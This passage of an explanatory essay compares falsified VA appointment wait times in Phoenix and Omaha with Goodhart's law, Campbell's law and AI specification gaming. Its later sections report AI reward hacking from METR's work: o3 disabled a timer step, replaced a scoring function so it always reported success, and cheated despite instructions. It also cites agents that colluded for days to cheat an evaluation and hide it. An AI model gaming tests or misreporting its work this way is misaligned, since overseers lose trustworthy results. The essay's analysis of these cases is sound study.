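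Congress meanwhile tied access to care to waiting times. Obama signed the Veterans' Access, Choice, and Accountability Act on 7 August 2014, according to The White House's *Health Care*. The subsequent Choice Program expanded access to care for veterans who faced waits of more than 30 days, according to News From The States' *Federal staffing deficits negatively affected Southern Nevada VA, report says*. A 2018 law, the MISSION Act, replaced it with a permanent programme of community care, in which private providers treat veterans at the VA's expense. Since June 2019, veterans have qualified if the VA cannot see them within 20 days for primary or mental health care, or within 28 days for specialty care.

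The count now starts on the file entry date, the day a veteran or doctor makes the request. It should therefore include the time between request and booking, which Phoenix left unmeasured, if staff record the request promptly. But if the doctor and the veteran agree on a date beyond the 20- or 28-day limit, the veteran does not qualify based on waiting time.

Suppose a doctor refers a patient to a specialist on 1 March, and the first VA opening is on 20 April. If the requested appointment date is 10 March, the patient can go to a private specialist. If it is 5 April, the patient has to wait for the VA unless another rule applies, such as the one for long drives. Managers no longer lose bonuses over long waits, but a long wait can still send a patient to private care. The VA spent about $36 billion on such care, which it calls community care, in fiscal year 2024.

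### Omaha's 29-day default

In March 2024 the Omaha VA Medical Center in Nebraska began filling in the requested date on doctors' referrals automatically, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *A Prohibited Default in the Clinically Indicated Date Field* (2025). The software entered a date 28 days after the request. The VA counts the day of the request as day one, so this date fell on day 29, one day past the limit for specialty care. Doctors could change the date, but the hospital's leaders had not made sure that all of them knew this.

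From 7 March to 11 April, while the default was in place, 8,517 referrals for 6,029 veterans had a 29-day date. Doctors may have chosen some of those dates themselves, and some of the veterans may have qualified for private care in other ways.

The chief of staff said that doctors had been requesting care sooner than patients needed it, which sent veterans to private clinics when the hospital could have treated them a little later. He had some evidence, such as a referral that asked for a same-day visit for routine nail trimming. But giving patients with very different needs the same date does not correct such mistakes.

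He also said he had thought the default fell within the 28-day limit. That belief might explain the specialty referrals, but it cannot explain the 536 mental health, extended care and primary care referrals with a 29-day date, because the limit for those was 20 days.

Officials had told the director and the chief of staff beforehand that VHA policy did not allow a default. The chief of staff ordered it anyway, writing, "This one is on me." Two weeks after the default took effect, he complained by email about doctors who were circumventing it. The regional network told the hospital to remove the default on 22 March, but the hospital took almost three more weeks to do so. The written policy had only implied the ban, however, and the VHA did not make it explicit until that November.

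The Phoenix schedulers had changed dates to later ones, which made waits look shorter in the hospital's statistics. Omaha's leaders changed much the same kind of date, but there a later date took away one of the patient's routes to private care.

### The 2026 audits

National audits published in June 2026 found many delays and errors but did not report falsification like that in Phoenix, though the inspectors had not set out to look for it. VA OIG's *Audit of Consult Timeliness for VA and Community Care* (2026) examined referrals from the last three months of 2024 and measured waits from the day of the request. Patients did not receive care within the applicable standard in 51 percent of referrals within the VA and 49 percent of those to private providers. A further check covering November 2025 to January 2026 found that the delays had continued. A later review found better results for mental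 health care, where most visits were timely but referrals were slow, according to Military Times' *Majority of VA mental health visits are timely, but referrals lag* (2026).

These results are poor, but they are a mildly encouraging sign about the data. In 2013, the VA's records showed a wait of zero days for two-thirds of established primary care patients in Phoenix. The newer records show half of all referrals as late, which does not make the department look good in the same way, although some of the dates may still be wrong.

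The companion report, VA OIG's *Audit of Veterans' Community Care Eligibility Determinations* (2026), covers the eligibility decision that Omaha had manipulated. Staff made an estimated 340,000 private-care referrals, about a quarter of the total, for veterans who did not qualify. They also booked about 1.8 million VA appointments for veterans who did qualify for private care, without documenting that anyone had assessed their eligibility. The number of mistaken referrals makes a deliberate national effort to keep patients inside the VA unlikely. The inspectors blamed guidance that conflicted with the law and software that did not show schedulers the openings at other VA hospitals.

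U.S. Medicine's *GAO Report Looked at Facilities in VISN 12* describes a similar finding for VA facilities in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin. The inspectors there mostly blamed structural mismanagement, although Republican legislators had accused VA hospitals of sabotaging community care to protect their own budgets.

The VHA still had no way to check whether schedulers were judging wait-time eligibility accurately. The Inspector General's office had learned of the Omaha default from two complaints to its hotline.

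## Is it a case of Goodhart's law, and how close is it to specification gaming?

The inspectors blamed the false waiting times on many causes. Academics who discussed the case mostly focused on one, the reward for reporting short waits, and called the result incentive gaming. Lamar Pierce, a professor of business strategy, said it was "nothing new" in a Washington University in St. Louis news release, *How incentive gaming may have played a role in the VA*. The University of Texas teaches the same idea to ethics students with *Gaming the System*, a case study from Ethics Unwrapped. The case study defines incentive gaming as finding ways to increase rewards for performance without performing better, and does not mention Goodhart.

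Weisbrod (2025), in *Financial Rewards for Health Care Program Outcomes*, compares the VA with hospices that seek out profitable patients and a company that sells a cancer drug only in vials that hold more than smaller patients need. VA hospital managers could have cut waits by hiring doctors, shortening visits or handing work to assistants, but changing the records was cheaper and hard for outsiders to detect.

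Weisbrod's account of Phoenix is not always reliable. It describes a secret set of true records beside an official set of false ones, but the inspectors found no second set. The printouts were requests waiting for entry, and when clerks overwrote a booking, the original date disappeared. Weisbrod also attributes the gap between the reported average wait and the inspectors' figure to overwriting, but the inspectors attributed most of it to delays before the create date, which a clerk could cause without entering anything false. *An Evaluation of Alternatives for Providing Care to Veterans*, which compares Phoenix with an English hospital scandal, puts more than 1,400 veterans on a "secret" list, but that was roughly the number on the official list.

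Some writers on public administration did not blame measurement. Good Authority's *The VA scandal shows good measurement needs good management* traced the scandal to the old maxim that what gets measured gets done. Kelman (2014), in *VA waiting lists and performance measurement*, argued that the accusations, if true, showed how powerful performance measurement was. That is partly right, since people have no reason to falsify a number that nobody cares about. But the inspectors' samples suggest that in Phoenix the target changed the records much more than it changed the care veterans received.

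The case is hard to find in writing on AI. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) makes a point that Phoenix would also have illustrated, but it takes its health care example from England, where official figures showed 90 percent of emergency patients seen within four hours and only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they were. Its other examples include American schools where staff altered test scores, and the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts under pressure to sell more products to each customer.

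### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The popular version of Goodhart's law is too loose to test. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define it more narrowly as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the VHA case, the goal is prompt care and the proxy is the recorded wait. Each of their four variants resembles something that happened in Phoenix, though some resemblances are slight.

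The regressional variant can occur without cheating. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, anyone who picks the best scores also picks lucky errors. Suppose true waits and recording errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across hospitals. A hospital that reports a wait 20 days below average then has an expected true wait only 10 days below average. Such luck may have helped Helman, who presented one month's figure as the whole year's, but it cannot have helped much, because the inspectors' estimates for that month and for the year were close.

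In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy reaches values outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. The wait for the third-next-available appointment is a fair guide to access when nearly everyone who wants a visit is on the calendar. In Phoenix, that wait was shortest while many new patients were on the Electronic Wait List instead of the calendar.

That happened because the hospital had moved patients off the calendar, which makes the causal variant relevant. In this variant, the regulator (whoever uses the metric to steer the system) does something that breaks the metric's link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades, which raises the grades without anyone learning more. Overwriting a desired date has the same effect. But they add that the example is causal only if the teacher is the regulator. If someone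 else is using the grades, the teacher's changes are adversarial.

The Phoenix hospital had regulators at two levels. Its managers chose the measure for the "Wildly Important Goal" and also lowered it by reorganising bookings, so this was a causal Goodhart effect. For the 14-day target, the VHA was the regulator and the hospital's staff were the agents, which made the effect adversarial.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the form of the adversarial variant that involves incentives a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their notation, the incentive changes what the agent wants:

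*agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's metric*

A clerk might want to help veterans and get through the day's calls. Once supervisors check every wait of more than 14 days, the clerk also wants the recorded wait to be short. The clerk then finds something else that affects the metric, which the VHA had ignored or treated as fixed, and changes it. In Phoenix this was the date in the scheduling system. The VHA's formula worked only if staff entered dates promptly and truthfully, and entering them late or falsely could shorten the recorded wait. The cobra effect covers both the altered dates and the held requests, and fits the case better than the other variants of Goodhart's law.

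### Did the target spoil a good measure?

Goodhart was describing a regularity that holds until someone relies on it for control. The VA's waiting-time data may never have been accurate enough to provide one. The Inspector General's reports and Schoenhard's memorandum had cast doubt on the data before the 14-day target existed. The desired date looks especially unreliable, since schedulers often got it wrong even in GAO's hypothetical bookings, where an error could not have improved anyone's score.

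The pressure may have begun before the 14-day target, with the 30-day goal of 1995. According to Weisbrod, GAO found in 2001 that only about a third of the VA hospitals it audited were meeting that goal. By fiscal year 2010, the VHA's own records showed nearly all appointments meeting it. If the records were accurate at the start of that decade and false by the end, they became less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. But the first figure is a share of hospitals and the second is a share of appointments, and care may have improved in between. A proper test would need waiting times from before 1995, collected by someone with no stake in the results.

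Phoenix offers better evidence of Goodhart's law. While the eligibility staff still booked first appointments, the create date was close to the date of the request, so the recorded wait was close to the true one. After they stopped in February 2013, the create date often fell weeks or months after the request, and the recorded wait left out that time. A fairly good measure became a bad one in the same year that the VA began judging new patients' waits by it. However, the inspectors did not establish that anyone had changed the procedure to improve the score. Even so, Goodhart's law describes the create date much better than the desired date, which schedulers had been getting wrong all along.

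### Campbell's law

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, avoids this difficulty. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The law can apply even to an indicator that was unsound from the start, since a doubtful figure can become more corrupt. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) contrasts Campbell, who saw participants exploiting metrics, with the economist Goodhart, who noticed that inferences about a system break down when the rules change.

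Both parts of Campbell's law fit the Phoenix case. Schedulers corrupted the indicator by changing dates. The pursuit of a better figure also distorted the work. One scheduler said, for example, that clinics had appointments cancelled to keep a third slot open.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law within the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but they use the name only when agents exploit a metric without any incentive from the regulator. By that definition, the VA case is a cobra effect instead, because the VA tied pay to waiting times. Campbell's own wording doesn't include this restriction, so his law is still the better short description of the whole case.

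Neither label distinguishes a badly designed rule from one that people break. Manheim treats cheating, meaning explicit rule-breaking, as a separate failure from a measure that is poorly aligned with its goal. The VA had both problems. Measuring waits from when a clerk makes an entry would misstate some of them even if every clerk were honest. Replacing the date a veteran asked for with a different one is cheating, and it would make even a much better measure inaccurate.

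### Specification gaming and reward tampering

AI researchers similarly distinguish specification gaming from reward tampering. Specification gaming exploits how a designer has defined success. DeepMind (2020) compared it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers instead of learning the material. Reward tampering goes further, and the company Synthesis AI describes it as actively changing the reward or the mechanism that computes it.

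Holding back requests resembles specification gaming. A clerk who left a printout in a desk for two months shortened the recorded wait without falsifying anything. Some English ambulance services did something similar. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, the Department of Health reported in 2006 that six of 31 services had failed to record their response times accurately, in some cases because they did not start the clock as soon as the emergency call came in.

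Specification gaming does not require an intention to cheat, but the behaviour has to arise or persist because it scores well. The orthopaedic referrals that a clerk found in a drawer shortened the recorded waits by accident, so on their own they were bad filing rather than gaming. But Phoenix reviewed long recorded waits, so mistakes that made waits look shorter could go uncorrected and become habits. Training an AI system by trial and error is roughly similar, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not anyone wanted it.

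Overwriting the desired date is closer to reward tampering, although a clerk in Phoenix could easily enter a false date but could not change the VHA's formula. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a near equivalent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that would run as fast as possible. The program o3 wrote copied the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the real running time, so the recorded time was almost zero. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

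| Practice in Phoenix | What it changed | Closest AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a new patient's request before entering it | When the clock started | Specification gaming |
| Cancelling visits to keep a third slot open | The calendar behind the score | Specification gaming |
| Booking new patients only about 30 days ahead | Which appointments existed to count | Specification gaming, if anyone did it for the score |
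| Entering an open slot as the desired date | The record of what the patient wanted | Reward tampering, unless the clerk had misunderstood the rule |
| Rebooking a visit to reset its dates | The record of the original booking | Reward tampering |

### Gaming an evaluation or degrading it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, draw the line differently. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluator sees only some of them. The agent follows the score instead of the designer's real objective to a degree λ, so it gives any aspect the evaluator cannot see only (1 − λ) times the weight it deserves.

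In Phoenix, the days between a request and its create date were invisible in this sense. If λ were 0.8, to take an illustrative number, staff would have given those days a fifth of the weight that the VHA would have wanted. Inspectors found that only about three people regularly worked through the new patients' requests. This fits the prediction that staff would give those days too little weight, but a shortage of clerks could have had the same result.

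Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime, because the agent treats the evaluation as fixed. In their Campbell regime, the agent also puts effort into degrading the evaluation. Their definition of degrading covers producing outputs that are harder for the evaluator to assess, but not changing the evaluator's code.

By this standard, holding requests could be worse than falsifying dates. After a clerk overwrote a date, the inspectors could still search the patient's records for an earlier sign that the patient had wanted care, but they had nothing to search once the printouts were destroyed.

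Wang and Huang write that economists have theorised about this kind of degradation but have never cleanly observed it in a human organisation. Phoenix may be an example, but it is not a clean one, because staff had a privacy reason for destroying the printouts and the VHA attributed the gap in its national data to a technical fault.

The case also fits poorly with their unproved conjecture that agents start degrading an evaluation only above some threshold of capability, because leaving a printout in a desk takes no special ability. It fits better with their expectation that manipulation begins where it gains an agent more than further honest work would. Phoenix could not offer many more appointments without more doctors, but delaying an entry cost the hospital nothing.

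### Where the comparison breaks down

The obvious difference between the VA scandal and specification gaming used to be that VA staff understood their target was supposed to get veterans seen sooner. In an email reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a clerk at one VA hospital admitted to "gaming the system a bit" and explained that the front office got very upset when waits exceeded 14 days. Early AI examples involved no such understanding. METR mentions a program that was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners but had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. As late as 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

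The difference has since narrowed. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also acknowledges that models may treat certain tests as puzzles where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. An answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what guided the model's behaviour, but METR found explicit plans to cheat in samples of o3's reasoning that OpenAI shared.

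*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together for days to cheat on an evaluation and make the cheating look legitimate. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, which treats knowledge as a matter of degree. Schedulers in Phoenix also varied in how knowingly they acted. Some had learned to enter the open slot as if that were the correct procedure, while others went back and changed dates because the waits were too long.

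The two cases are also alike in that written rules did not prevent gaming. The VHA's 2010 directive did not stop clerks from entering open appointment slots as patients' desired dates, and instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating. METR added four different instructions to one task and ran the model 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a separate test of five models, in which o3 cheated the most, often against instructions. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the tendency varied between models of the same period.

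A larger difference is the cause of the behaviour. o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR thinks that it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn a reward, and carried the habit over. A trained model may therefore keep cheating when nobody is offering a reward or threatening a punishment. VA schedulers, by contrast, were responding to what their superiors might do next. Some changed dates to keep their names off a supervisor's list, and would have had less reason to if the supervisor had stopped making it.

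The VA's gaming also depended on many people, and those who changed the dates did not gain the most. Helman received a raise and an award, while many clerks only avoided trouble. In AI training, by contrast, the score is used to adjust the same system that produced the behaviour. A hospital also has staff who can object, and in Phoenix the program analyst objected in 2013, months before Foote and Mitchell gave the inspectors their evidence.

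METR also had people attempt its tasks and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did, though on rare occasions testers did not start their clocks on time.
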